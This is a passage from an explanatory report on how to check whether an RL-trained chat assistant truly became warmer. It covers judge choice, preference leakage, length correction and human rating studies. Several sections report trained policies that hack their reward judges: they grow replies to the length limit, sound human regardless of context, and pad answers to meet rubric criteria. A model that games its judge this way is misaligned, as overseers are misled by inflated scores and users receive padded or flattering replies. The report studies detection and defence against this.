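A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse responses, if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final model from the medical run with the strong judge against the model it started from. When the panel judged with the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged without the rubrics, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%. Their ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

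| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The responses had also grown from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778.

The rubrics probably explain this. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted almost 13,000 criteria by what a judge had to check. Criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as at least three symptoms of a disease, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria about avoiding errors or leaving things out carried only 8.6%. It is easier for people who write rubrics to list the facts a good answer needs than every way it might go wrong. Under such a rubric, adding a paragraph is usually worthwhile, because it may meet another criterion and would lose few points for being padding or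 wrong. During training, the share of "contains something" criteria that the responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria met for avoiding faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

This evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. They did not train on a more balanced rubric to see whether the problem went away. The judges without rubrics weren't neutral either. Their instructions were to rate conciseness, count false claims, and mark a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Those instructions are sensible, but they target the faults that the training had encouraged, so different instructions might have produced a smaller reversal. No human readers took part in this comparison.

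Even so, the result suggests that reusing the training rubric in the evaluation is risky. Although the reference judges were independent of the training, they would have reported a clear success if they had used the rubric. Half of the company's warmth rubric is about faults, which reduces the risk, but the reference judges still shouldn't see the rubric when they give their overall preferences.

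### Reward models that passed their tests

Could the company avoid the problem by testing its training judge thoroughly beforehand? Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a similar goal in *Echo-N1*, which was to train a chat companion to be empathetic and sound human. To make it sound human, they built a judge that labelled a reply as written by a person or a machine. One version saw only the reply, and another also saw the preceding conversation.

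The version without context scored higher on both tests. It was right on 90.8% of a standard test, against 89.5% for the version with context, and on 90.6% of a set of deliberately difficult examples, against 31.3%. But when Zhang and colleagues used it as a training judge, the policy learned to sound natural whether or not its replies made sense in the conversation, so only the version with context was usable for training. A reply like "ugh, that's the worst" sounds human whether the user has lost a job or asked for a recipe, and a judge that isn't given the user's message can't penalise the reply when it doesn't fit.

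Their empathy judges showed the same reversal. A reward model that gave each reply a single score picked the more empathetic reply in 98% of test pairs, against 93.3% for a judge that reasoned in words before choosing. During training, the policy learned within a few steps that the reward model scored long replies higher, and its replies quickly grew to the maximum length allowed. The preferred replies in the reward model's own training data had usually been longer. The reasoning judge was much more resistant to hacking, though it had other advantages, including a good reference reply to compare each new one with. When Zhang and colleagues gave the reward model reference replies as well, the hacking began after about 4,000 samples instead of 3,000.

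A test set measures how often a judge errs on existing responses. Training searches for new responses that the judge overrates, and it can repeat a successful one indefinitely. A judge that is wrong about only 2% of test pairs can still be a poor training judge if a single habit, such as writing at length, reliably triggers the error. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* found that policies fooled more accurate judges less deeply, so testing a judge beforehand is still worthwhile, but it can't replace checks during training.

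### Choosing a checkpoint

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, describe a practical routine for such checks. Every 20 steps, their training judge (GPT-4o mini) and a stronger reference judge (Claude Sonnet 4.6) graded the same responses to prompts from outside the training data. Yang and colleagues tracked four quantities:

- the reference score
- the gap between the two judges' scores
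- the share of criteria that the training judge credited and the reference judge rejected
- the reward on the kind of prompt used in training, which shows whether a supposed remedy is merely slowing the learning

In the medical run, both judges' scores rose at first. The reference judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 points to 44.

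Yang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the size of the gap between the two curves, because one judge may be more lenient than the other. Constant leniency shifts a whole curve up or down, but it can't make one curve fall while the other rises. They concede that they could still be misled if the reference judge's errors changed as the policy changed.

The company has to adapt this routine, because its training judge is a reward model whose scores have no fixed zero, so it can't subtract a reference judge's scores from them. It can turn both into win rates instead. At each checkpoint, the new policy answers 200 held-out messages. For each message, the company checks whether the reward model scores the new reply above the old version's reply, and asks a reference judge which of the two is better. Both curves then start at 50%. The results might look like this:

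| Step | Win rate, training judge | Win rate, reference judge | Gap (points) | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 90 |
| 100 | 64% | 60% | 4 | 105 |
| 200 | 76% | 66% | 10 | 120 |
| 300 | 85% | 68% | 17 | 150 |
| 400 | 91% | 63% | 28 | 210 |
| 500 | 95% | 57% | 38 | 290 |

The company would release step 500 if it relied on the training judge. The reference judge's win rate peaks at step 300, but with 200 messages it has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so the 68% at step 300 is effectively tied with the 66% at step 200. The company should release step 200, which is the safer choice in a tie because it has moved less from the starting model and its replies are shorter.

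The gap at step 200 is already 10 points, and that alone is no cause for alarm. Training aims at one judge, so we would expect that judge's win rate to rise faster even when the replies are improving. The direction of the reference curve matters more. Plotted together, the curves can help to tell several situations apart:

| What is happening | Training judge | Reference judge | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
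| The replies are improving | Rises | Rises | Length changes little, or for good reason |
| The policy exploits the training judge from the start | Rises | Stays flat | The gap widens from the first checkpoints |
| Overoptimization | Rises | Rises, peaks and falls | The gap widens fastest after the peak |
| The training judge rewards length | Rises | Flattens or falls | Length climbs with the reward, perhaps up to the limit |
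| The rubric leaves out something important | Rises | Rises if it uses the same rubric | Judges without the rubric prefer the old version |
| Both judges share a bias | Rises | Rises | None on the plot, so people have to read the replies |

The choice of checkpoint matters much more in some runs than in others. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak judge, stopping at the end instead of at the peak lowered the reference score by about two points. In Yang and colleagues' science run, it lowered the score by more than 21 points, from 67.5% to about 46%. Their remedy, Rubric Dropout, ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick is rewarded every time. It raised the average reference score late in that run from 50.4% to as much as 57.4%. But the peaks were close, at 67.5% without the remedy and 69.8% with it, so picking the right checkpoint helped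 more than the remedy.

Reference judging at every checkpoint can be expensive; Yang and colleagues' reference judge cost 20 times as much as their training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal for policies trained on rubrics. They showed the policy the rubric, had it write responses, and measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, whereas the training reward always peaked at or near the end. The signal can help narrow the search for the best checkpoint, but it can't reveal a fault in the rubric.

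The highest score among several checkpoints is also likely to be partly luck, so it tends to overstate how good that checkpoint is. If six checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, the best score would be about 1.27 standard errors too high on average, or roughly four points with 200 messages. The real effect is probably smaller, because scores on the same messages tend to have correlated errors. The company should still reserve a fresh batch of messages for scoring only the chosen checkpoint, and report that win rate instead of the 66%.

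## Choosing AI judges that did not supply the reward

The company chose step 200 based on a reference judge's preferences. If that judge makes the same mistakes as the training judge, both win rates will rise whether or not the replies improve. The company therefore needs a judge that is likely to make different mistakes, and an estimate of how often that judge agrees with people about warmth.

### What makes a judge independent

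The company's reward model learned from an AI labeller's preferences, so training has pushed the policy towards those preferences. A reference judge is independent to the extent that it doesn't share them.

Models from one developer are usually trained on overlapping text and towards a similar style, so a newer or larger version of the labeller is a poor choice of judge. A model from another developer isn't always independent either, because developers sometimes train on text that other companies' models wrote. If the reference judge's prompt contains the same written principle as the labeller's, anything the principle leaves out will be missing from both sets of judgments.

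Suppose the labeller favours undeserved compliments, and the trained model includes them in 40% of its replies. A related judge prefers the new model's reply in 80% of those comparisons and in half of the rest. The new model's win rate is then 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 50%, or 62%. A judge without that preference would give a win rate of 50%, so the whole improvement comes from the preference that the labeller and the related judge share.

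*Preference Leakage* (Li and others, 2025) named this problem, in which AI judges favour models trained on data written by the judge itself or by a related model. Two models are related if one was trained from the other or if both belong to the same family. The paper's experiments mainly concerned models that imitated another model's text. RLAIF trains a model directly on the labeller's preferences, so the risk is probably at least as great.

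A related problem is self-preference, where a judge favours its own text. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the known biases of AI judges. It is easy to design a bad test for it. In *StoryMI*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six models write counselling dialogues and used one of them, GPT-5 Nano, as a judge. To check for self-preference, they had an outside model, GLM-5, grade the same dialogues. GPT-5 Nano gave its own dialogues 4.45 out of 5 and GLM-5 gave them 4.69, so they concluded that GPT-5 Nano wasn't inflating its scores.

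GPT-5 Nano scored all of the top four models lower than GLM-5 did, but the gap was only 0.24 points for itself, compared with an average of 0.42 for the other three. It also ranked itself first, whereas GLM-5 ranked Phi-4 first. These differences are small and may be due to chance, but they show why the test should compare how a judge scores its own outputs with how it scores other models'.

For the company, a judge related to the labeller is a more serious problem than a judge related to the assistant. Both versions of the assistant come from the same base model, so a judge that favours that model family's style will tend to favour both. Only the new version has been trained to score well with the labeller, so a judge with similar preferences to the labeller's will tend to favour it over the old one.

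In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) trained Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to comment on stories, a task close to the novelist's request, and used larger models from the same families as judges. The reward came from a set of small models trained on human ratings, so the judges were related to the policies but not to the source of the reward. This design is reasonable for comparing a policy with its own starting point but riskier for comparing it with a competitor.

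### Checks on a judge's verdicts

Factors unrelated to warmth can still sway an independent judge, but the company can check for most of them with little effort.

The company should start by showing the judge every pair in both orders, as Lee and colleagues did with their AI labeller. Stahl and colleagues counted a judge's preference only if it was the same both times. Suppose that out of 200 pairs, the judge picks the new version both times in 96, the old version both times in 54, and a different version each time in 50. Counting each reversal as half a win gives the new version 121 out of 200, or 60.5%. Dropping the reversals gives 96 out of 150, or 64%. The company should choose one method in advance and report the reversals too, because they show that the judge's preference was unstable on a quarter of the pairs.

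Asking a judge the same question repeatedly measures its random variation. In the screening tests by Plesner and colleagues, Gemma 4 31B scored 96% for consistency across repeated gradings, while GPT oss 20B scored only 75%. When Claude Opus 4.6 graded three criteria at a time with little reasoning, it matched its own more careful verdicts 95.5% of the time. Taking the majority of several answers reduces this variation, but it doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for responses that contain compliments.

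Length needs a different approach, because swapping and repeating leave its effect untouched. The best-known correction dates from 2024, when Dubois and colleagues added one to AlpacaEval, an automatic leaderboard that compared each model's replies with those of a fixed baseline. They fitted a regression to the judge's choices. In simplified form it is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × L

where p is the probability that the judge prefers the new reply and L is the difference in length. The constant b captures how much the judge's preference depends on length, and a captures what remains when the lengths are equal. (AlpacaEval's version also allowed for how difficult each instruction was.) Setting L to zero gives the corrected win rate.

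In the earlier example of a judge that may reward length, the new version won 65% of all pairs, including 80% of those where its reply was longer and 42.5% of those where it was shorter. If L is 1 for a longer reply and −1 for a shorter one, the left-hand side is 1.39 for the longer replies and −0.30 for the shorter ones, so a is their midpoint, 0.54, and b is 0.84. With L at zero, the win rate is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.54)), or 63%.

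Length has a strong effect, but the correction is only two points because the new reply was longer in just 60% of the pairs. If it had been longer in 95% of them, the raw win rate would have been 78% and the corrected rate would still have been 63%.

AlpacaEval's formula is now mainly of historical interest, but the method is still used. Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on public votes, later added terms for headings, bold text and lists because formatting can also sway judges. The company can do the same or remove the formatting before judging.

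Since some of the extra length may be sympathy and not padding, the company should report both the raw and the corrected win rates.

If judges give grades instead of picking a winner, the grading scale also matters. Li and colleagues had twelve graduate students and six language models grade the same 150 items on three scales. They measured agreement with intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if one side is consistently more generous. Agreement between the average person and the average model was 0.853 on a scale of 0 to 5, 0.805 on 0 to 10, and 0.840 on 0 to 100.

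However, for open-ended chat, the type of task closest to the company's, the 0 to 10 scale did best, at 0.570 against 0.517 for 0 to 5. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of scale. On the 0 to 5 scale, GPT-4o reached 0.816 and Mistral 7B only 0.596. The company should test a scale on a small sample and then keep to it, because scores from different scales aren't interchangeable.

The last check is to use several judges, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with their panel of three. If three judges are each right 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 75% of the time, so the panel costs more than a single judge and is no more accurate.

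Real panels are somewhere in between, and their agreement alone doesn't show where. The three reference models that Plesner and colleagues used were unanimous on 81.5% of 454 criteria, which could reflect shared accuracy or shared error. It helps to report each judge's results separately. On the full sets of tasks, policies trained with the cheapest judge, GPT oss 20B, trailed the best policies by 5.0 points according to Claude Opus 4.6, 2.1 according to Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.9 according to GPT-5.5. The similar gaps under Gemini and GPT-5.5 are some evidence that GPT-5.5's result isn't due to preference leakage, even though GPT-5.5 and GPT oss 20B come from the same developer.

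### Does agreement predict good training?

Plesner and colleagues tested whether the judge that agrees best with a trusted reference is also a good one to train on. They screened 52 models as judges on medical questions from HealthBench by comparing their verdicts with those of Claude Opus 4.6. Agreement ranged from 50.9% to 95.5%, excluding one model that scored 100% because it failed to answer 99.1% of the time and was marked on a single criterion.

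They chose 12 of the models as training judges and used them to train Qwen3 policies of up to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were medical ones from HealthBench and legal and financial ones from PRBench, which also has rubrics written by experts. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 then scored the finished policies. In each subject, some judges with higher agreement trained worse policies:

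| Subject | Training judge | Agreement with the references | Score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT oss 20B | 84% | 0.37 |
| Medicine | Grok 4.20 | 78% | 0.46 |
| Finance | GPT oss 120B | 90% | 0.38 |
| Finance | Qwen3 Next 80B | 81% | 0.45 |
| Law | GPT oss 120B | 89% | 0.37 |
| Law | Qwen3 Next 80B | 80% | 0.41 |

Inexpensive judges often did well. Policies trained with Gemma 4 26B came within one point of the best on average, for about 1% of what the reference judges would have cost. (Plesner and colleagues picked out this judge after seeing the results, so another project might not be as lucky with it.)

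These reversals are less certain than they look because Plesner and colleagues did not repeat the runs in a controlled way and scored the legal and financial policies on only about 55 tasks each. Length may also explain at least one result. Responses were cut off at 5,000 tokens, and in the finance run with GPT oss 120B the share that hit this limit rose from 9% to 96%, so that policy may have scored badly because its answers were incomplete.

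Very low agreement with the references was a useful warning sign. LFM2 24B agreed with them on about half of the medical criteria, which is close to guessing, and the smallest policy trained on its verdicts went from answers of about 800 tokens to about one. Moderate agreement did not guarantee that training would improve the policy. Qwen3 8B agreed with the references on 77% of the criteria for the hard medical questions, yet with it as the judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy's score fell from 0.16 to 0.08. That policy was a copy of its own judge, but self-judging can't be the whole explanation, because the two smaller policies also got worse with the same judge.

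Agreement between judges is an imperfect guide, partly because training depends on differences in score between responses to the same prompt. Suppose a reference judge gives four replies to the novelist 4, 5, 6 and 7 out of ten, and a training judge gives them 7, 8, 9 and 10. The judges disagree on every score, but training on either set of scores would have the same effect on the policy. Another judge could match the reference on most replies and still get the one comparison that matters wrong.

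Razin and colleagues proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that a perfectly accurate reward model can teach more slowly than a less accurate one whose scores vary more. For example, one reward model might score three replies 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, while another scores them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. They are equally accurate because they rank the replies in the same order, but ordinary policy-gradient training changes the policy in proportion to differences in reward, so the first model's narrow spread produces very small updates. The variance also depends on what the policy writes, so the best teacher for one policy may be a poor teacher for another.

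This probably doesn't explain the results in the table. Plesner and colleagues used a training method that rescales the rewards within each group of responses, which would make those two sets of scores identical. With that method, low variance matters mainly when all the responses get the same score or when the differences are so small that they are mostly noise.

Public benchmarks for reward models and judges, such as RewardBench and JudgeBench, have the same limitation, because they test a judge on a fixed set of responses. Plesner and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores associated with the choice of judge such tests could explain. Across most of their results, accuracy against the references accounted for about 65% of it. When they looked only at the 8-billion-parameter policies and included the runs in which Qwen3 8B was the judge, the best of their agreement measures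 accounted for only about 10%. Consistency across repeated gradings explained almost none of the variation in the larger set of results.

A benchmark can therefore rule out a bad training judge, but it is not a reliable way to choose between decent ones. It is also a poor guide to how a judge will perform on new kinds of text. On data like their training data, the reward models that Stahl and colleagues trained correlated with human ratings at 0.54 to 0.87, depending on which quality was being rated. On feedback from the later human study, the correlation for overall constructiveness was 0.43. A group of AI judges did slightly worse, at 0.38.

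### How closely AI judges match people on tone

A reference judge has to prefer the replies that people would prefer, but unlike a training judge, it doesn't have to teach the policy anything. For tone, recent evidence on whether AI judges match people's preferences is mixed, and the results are weakest for the qualities the company cares about most.

Meng and colleagues compared their two AI judges with two annotators trained in clinical psychology, who rated 120 of the counselling dialogues. The judges' ratings of whether a dialogue made progress correlated with the annotators' at 0.43 and 0.54. The correlations were 0.01 and 0.17 for naturalness, and 0.01 and 0.03 for empathy, which is practically no relationship.

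Part of the reason may be that the judges hardly used the scale. They gave GPT-5 Nano's dialogues average empathy scores of 4.90 and 4.98 out of 5. When almost everything gets top marks, the small differences that remain are mostly noise, so the correlation will be low even if the judges and the annotators broadly agree that the dialogues are empathetic. But judges that score this way can't help a company choose between two good versions.

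The same thing happened with a stronger model in *EmplifAI* (She, Kanashiro Pereira and colleagues, 2026). Several models wrote short Japanese conversations between a patient with a chronic illness and a supporter, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and a group of crowdworkers rated the conversations. For three weaker models, the correlation between the AI and human scores for general empathy ranged from 0.46 to 0.72. For the strongest model, OpenAI's o3-pro, the correlation was undefined because Gemini gave every one of its conversations 5 out of 5.

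The crowdworkers gave o3-pro an average of 4.03 for empathy and a DeepSeek model 4.04, whereas Gemini had put o3-pro ahead by 0.75 points. The crowdworkers rated DeepSeek higher on how secure the patient would feel, reversing Gemini's order. When She and colleagues read the conversations where the scores differed most, they found that o3-pro tended to offer polite, constructive solutions when the patient wanted someone to acknowledge their distress. In one case it pointed out the patient's mistake and added that it wasn't too late to correct it. A judge that favours such replies might reward the company's assistant for hurrying the novelist towards her next step.

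Using two AI judges doesn't necessarily help. In *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?*, Zhou, Guan and Zhang (2026) had language models converse as friends or romantic partners, with some prompted to act anxious, distant or secure. Two AI judges and four people rated 192 conversations by six of these models. Agreement, measured by Kendall's W, which is 1 when all raters rank the models identically, was 0.971 among the AI judges and 0.579 among the people.

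W is hard to compare between groups of different sizes, because two raters who rank at random will average 0.5 and four will average 0.25. Converted to the average correlation between pairs of raters, the figures are 0.94 for the AI judges and 0.44 for the people. The gap is still large, but the individual rankings suggest an unexpected reason for it:

| Model and assigned manner | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5 | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
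|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, anxious | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, none | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, secure | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, none | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, fearful | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, distant | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

Everyone ranked the distant version of DeepSeek last or, in one case, second to last. Persons 2, 3 and 4 agreed closely with one another (correlations of 0.83 to 0.89) but much less with the AI judges (0.14 to 0.37). Person 1 ranked the models almost exactly as the AI judges did, which accounts for most of the low agreement among the people.

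Six models and four raters are too few to show which group is more typical, but they do show that two judges from different developers can agree almost perfectly and still favour a model that three out of four people placed fourth or fifth. That model had been prompted to act like someone who fears rejection and craves closeness. When it gave support, the AI judges rated that support 4.77 out of 5 on average, while the people rated it 3.59. A company that wants warmth without flattery should worry about a judge that rates this much reassurance so highly.

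AI judges sometimes agree with one another less than people do. In the study by Li and colleagues, the panel of models had a reliability of 0.632 on open-ended chat, compared with 0.899 for the people. There were twice as many people as models, which raises the people's figure, but not enough to explain the gap. Agreement among AI judges depends on the task and the models, and it doesn't show how well they match people in either study.

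Judges seem to be more useful when differences are large or questions are narrow. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, asked five models to explain what teachers meant in interviews. An AI judge's scores broadly followed human ratings when averaged by model, but diverged from them on individual excerpts, especially where the meaning wasn't literal. Han and colleagues recommend using such judges to eliminate weak models, not to replace human judgment.

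Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) took the narrower approach in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, using an AI judge to score messages from 968 people on six specific behaviours, such as acknowledging feelings and giving unsolicited advice, before and after some of them received coaching. The coached participants' scores improved, and in a follow-up, human raters also found conversations with that kind of behaviour more empathic. People wrote those messages, so the result may not carry over to a model trained to raise a judge's scores. Still, the company will probably get more reliable answers by asking the judge whether a reply mentions the novelist's twelve rejections than by asking how empathetic it is.

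## Designing the human rating study

The company can't assume that its AI judges rate tone the way people do, so it also needs people to compare the old and new versions of the assistant. It will use their ratings as direct evidence about the training and as a check on the AI judges, so a flaw in the human study would affect both.

### Who should rate

Crowdworkers are cheap and easy to find, but the quality of their work varies. *LongEval* (2023), a set of guidelines for evaluating long summaries, reports a test in which people tried to detect errors planted in summaries. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, were right 62% of the time, compared with 90% for freelancers with professional writing experience. The Mechanical Turk workers all had approval ratings of at least 90%, so a high approval rating doesn't remove the need for a screening test.

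However, the screening test has to suit the study's question. If the company hires only applicants who spot flattery, it will get raters who are good at detecting it but exclude people who enjoy it, whose preferences also count. For a study of which reply people prefer, the company should check that applicants pay attention, without selecting them by taste.

An editor is well placed to judge whether the novelist's page is extraordinary, but not how the assistant's reply feels after a twelfth rejection. The assistant's real users can report how it feels, but each usually sees only one version's reply, and those who rate it may not be typical. The company could therefore ask people who resemble its users which reply they would rather receive, and ask specialists whether the praise and advice are sound. The employees who defined warmth should not do either job, because they know how the company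 wants the new version to sound.

### Pairs, ties and blinding

Each rater reads the user's whole message with both replies side by side and picks the better one. This avoids the problem that people use rating scales differently. One rater might give the old and new replies 4 and 5 out of 5, while a harsher one gives them 2 and 3. Both prefer the new reply, but if the first rater had seen only the old reply and the second only the new one, the old version would have won by 4 to 3. Raters can pick a better reply even when both are bad, so the company should also ask them whether each reply would be acceptable on its own.

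Raters need a way to say that neither reply is better. The company then has to choose how to count these ties, as it did with the AI judge's reversals. Suppose the new version wins 360 of 800 comparisons, the old version wins 280 and 160 are ties. The new version's win rate is 55% if ties count as half a win for each version and 56% if they are dropped. Both figures come from the same surplus of 80 wins, and a statistical test gives almost the same result for each, so the choice mainly affects the reported win rate.

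Raters shouldn't know which version wrote which reply, or which one the company hopes will win. The company can remove names, randomise which reply appears on the left and give both the same formatting, but it can't hide the warmth. After twenty pairs, an attentive rater will notice that one reply usually opens with sympathy, and may start judging the type of reply rather than the reply in front of them. Giving each person only a few pairs reduces this risk. The company can also mix in pairs where both replies come from the same version, which makes the pattern harder to spot and shows whether a rater favours the left-hand side.

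### When kindness and accuracy conflict

In some pairs, one reply will be kinder and the other more accurate. If the instructions don't cover this case, each rater will decide for themselves which quality matters more, and the win rate will combine judgments made by different rules.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only answers that were both helpful and honest. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, raters put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Such instructions can affect which model wins, as can the instruction about evasive answers in *Constitutional AI*.

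The company can avoid imposing a single order by asking about each quality separately. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed with one another on 69% of comparisons for helpfulness and 67% for safety, but on only 62% when they had to give one overall preference. The drop suggests that people were weighing the two qualities differently, though agreement doesn't prove that the answers are right.

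The company should first ask raters which reply they would rather receive, without showing them its definition of warmth. It should then ask whether either reply contains undeserved praise or accepts a false claim, because raising flattery first would make raters look for it. If the company has decided that flattery disqualifies a reply, it can apply that rule itself using the answers to the second question.

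### How many comparisons

The study's size depends on the smallest improvement the company wants to detect. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means that if the improvement is real, the study has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference from an even split. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of independent comparisons is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4δ²) ≈ 1.96 / δ²

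where δ is the gap between the true win rate and 50%. The 1.96 in the bracket comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the power. For 90% power, 0.84 becomes 1.28 and the formula becomes 2.63/δ², the version that Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, recommends.

| True win rate | Comparisons for 80% power | Comparisons for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 6,600 |
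| 55% | 780 | 1,050 |
| 60% | 195 | 260 |
| 65% | 87 | 117 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many comparisons. The formula counts only comparisons with a winner, so if a fifth end in ties, the company needs 975 comparisons to get 780 usable ones.

A study planned around the 66% win rate that the reference judge gave the new version would need only 77 comparisons, but if the true rate among people is 55%, it would detect that preference only about one time in seven. The company might then wrongly conclude that the versions are equally good because it asked too few people. Lee argues that this mistake is common. Among pairs of models with at least 200 votes on Chatbot Arena, 17.6% had win rates within ten points of an even split, a range in which 200 votes are often too few to detect a preference.

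Lee also suggests estimating the gap with a pilot study of 30 to 100 comparisons. In one example, a pilot of 50 gives a win rate of 56%, which implies a full study of 731 comparisons. But the margin of error on 50 comparisons is about 14 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 70%. A pilot is more useful for finding confusing instructions than for setting the size of the full study.

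Finding out which version is better takes fewer ratings than finding out by how much. If the new version wins 60% of 195 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval still runs from 53% to 67%. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a large comparison of speech systems for Indian languages, about 200 raters were enough to make a ranking of five systems nearly stable, but each system's score was still quite uncertain.

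### Why repeated ratings count for less

These numbers assume that every comparison is independent. If four people rate the same pair, their answers will tend to match because they are reading the same two replies. With m ratings per pair, the study is worth only

effective comparisons = total ratings / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two people's answers about the same pair. Suppose four people rate each of 200 pairs, giving 800 ratings, and ρ is 0.3. The study is then worth 800/1.9, or about 421 independent comparisons. Even an unlimited number of raters couldn't raise that above 200/0.3, or 667, which is too few to detect a 55% win rate reliably. The company would do better to collect one rating on each of 780 different messages.

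Ratings from the same person are related too, since someone who dislikes sympathy may reject the new version every time. The company should spread the work over many raters and account for repeated ratings when it calculates uncertainty, for example by resampling whole messages with all their ratings. It still needs several ratings on each of perhaps 150 messages to measure how much raters agree.

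### What agreement can and can't show

Raters will sometimes agree by luck, especially if they all choose the new version most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people rate the same 100 pairs. Both prefer the new version in 60 and the old version in 15, and they disagree on 25, so their observed agreement is 75%. One chooses the new version 75 times and the other 70 times. If they chose independently at those rates, they would agree on 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 of the pairs, or 60%. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or about 0.38. If each chose the new version half the time, the same 75% agreement would give a kappa of 0.5.

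Kappa and raw agreement can move in opposite directions. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of the wellbeing app Flourish, researchers sorted users' comments by theme. They reached 93% agreement and a kappa of 0.82 on whether a comment mentioned emotional benefits, but 95% and 0.79 for social benefits. The social theme was rarer, so two people could agree more often just by answering no. The company should report both measures, because a new version that wins more often will also raise chance agreement.

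Published rates of agreement on preferences are rarely very high. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and a separate group who produced none of its training data agreed 77% of the time. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, crowdworkers agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time.

Low agreement may mean careless rating, but it can also reflect real differences of taste. A 60% win rate could come from six readers in ten who always prefer the warm reply, or from readers who each choose it at random six times in ten. Either way, two readers will agree 0.6² + 0.4² of the time, or 52%. That is the rate expected by chance, so kappa is zero even if every reader is consistent. To tell these cases apart, the company can show the same readers some of the pairs again a week later. Readers with settled tastes will repeat their choices, while those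 choosing at random will repeat only about 52% of them.

### Two reliable panels that disagreed

A panel's members can agree closely and still be measuring the wrong thing. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) collected 1,600 summaries, one from each of 16 systems for each of 100 news articles. Five crowdworkers, and three experts who had written about summarisation research, scored each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance.

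The crowdworkers had strong records on Mechanical Turk, but their average scores barely correlated with the experts'. The experts gave one summary, which contained the phrase "caught on camera camera camera", 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, while the crowdworkers gave it 2.8 and 3.2.

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used the two panels to test an AI judge. Qwen2.5-32B scored all 1,600 summaries, and Narayanan compared the same scores with each panel. The ranges cover the four qualities:

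| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| AI judge with the experts | 0.43 to 0.61 |
| AI judge with the crowdworkers | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| Experts with the crowdworkers | 0.01 to 0.07 |
| One crowdworker with the other four | 0.61 to 0.63 |

The judge would have seemed reasonably good to a company that hired only experts and useless to one that hired only crowdworkers. A weak judge can't explain the difference, because the experts predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge did. As the judge's size increased from the smallest Qwen model to the largest, its average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the crowdworkers never rose above about 0.05.

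The crowdworkers were not answering at random, either. Narayanan calculated each panel's reliability, an estimate of how well its average score would correlate with that of a similar panel. For coherence, reliability was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers, so both panels would have passed a standard check for random error.

The panels seem to have responded to different things. The system that wrote a summary accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores, but only about 1% in the crowdworkers', which is what chance would produce. The source article accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores, against about 6% by chance. The crowdworkers were consistent about something that all the summaries of an article shared, but their scores couldn't be used to tell the systems apart.

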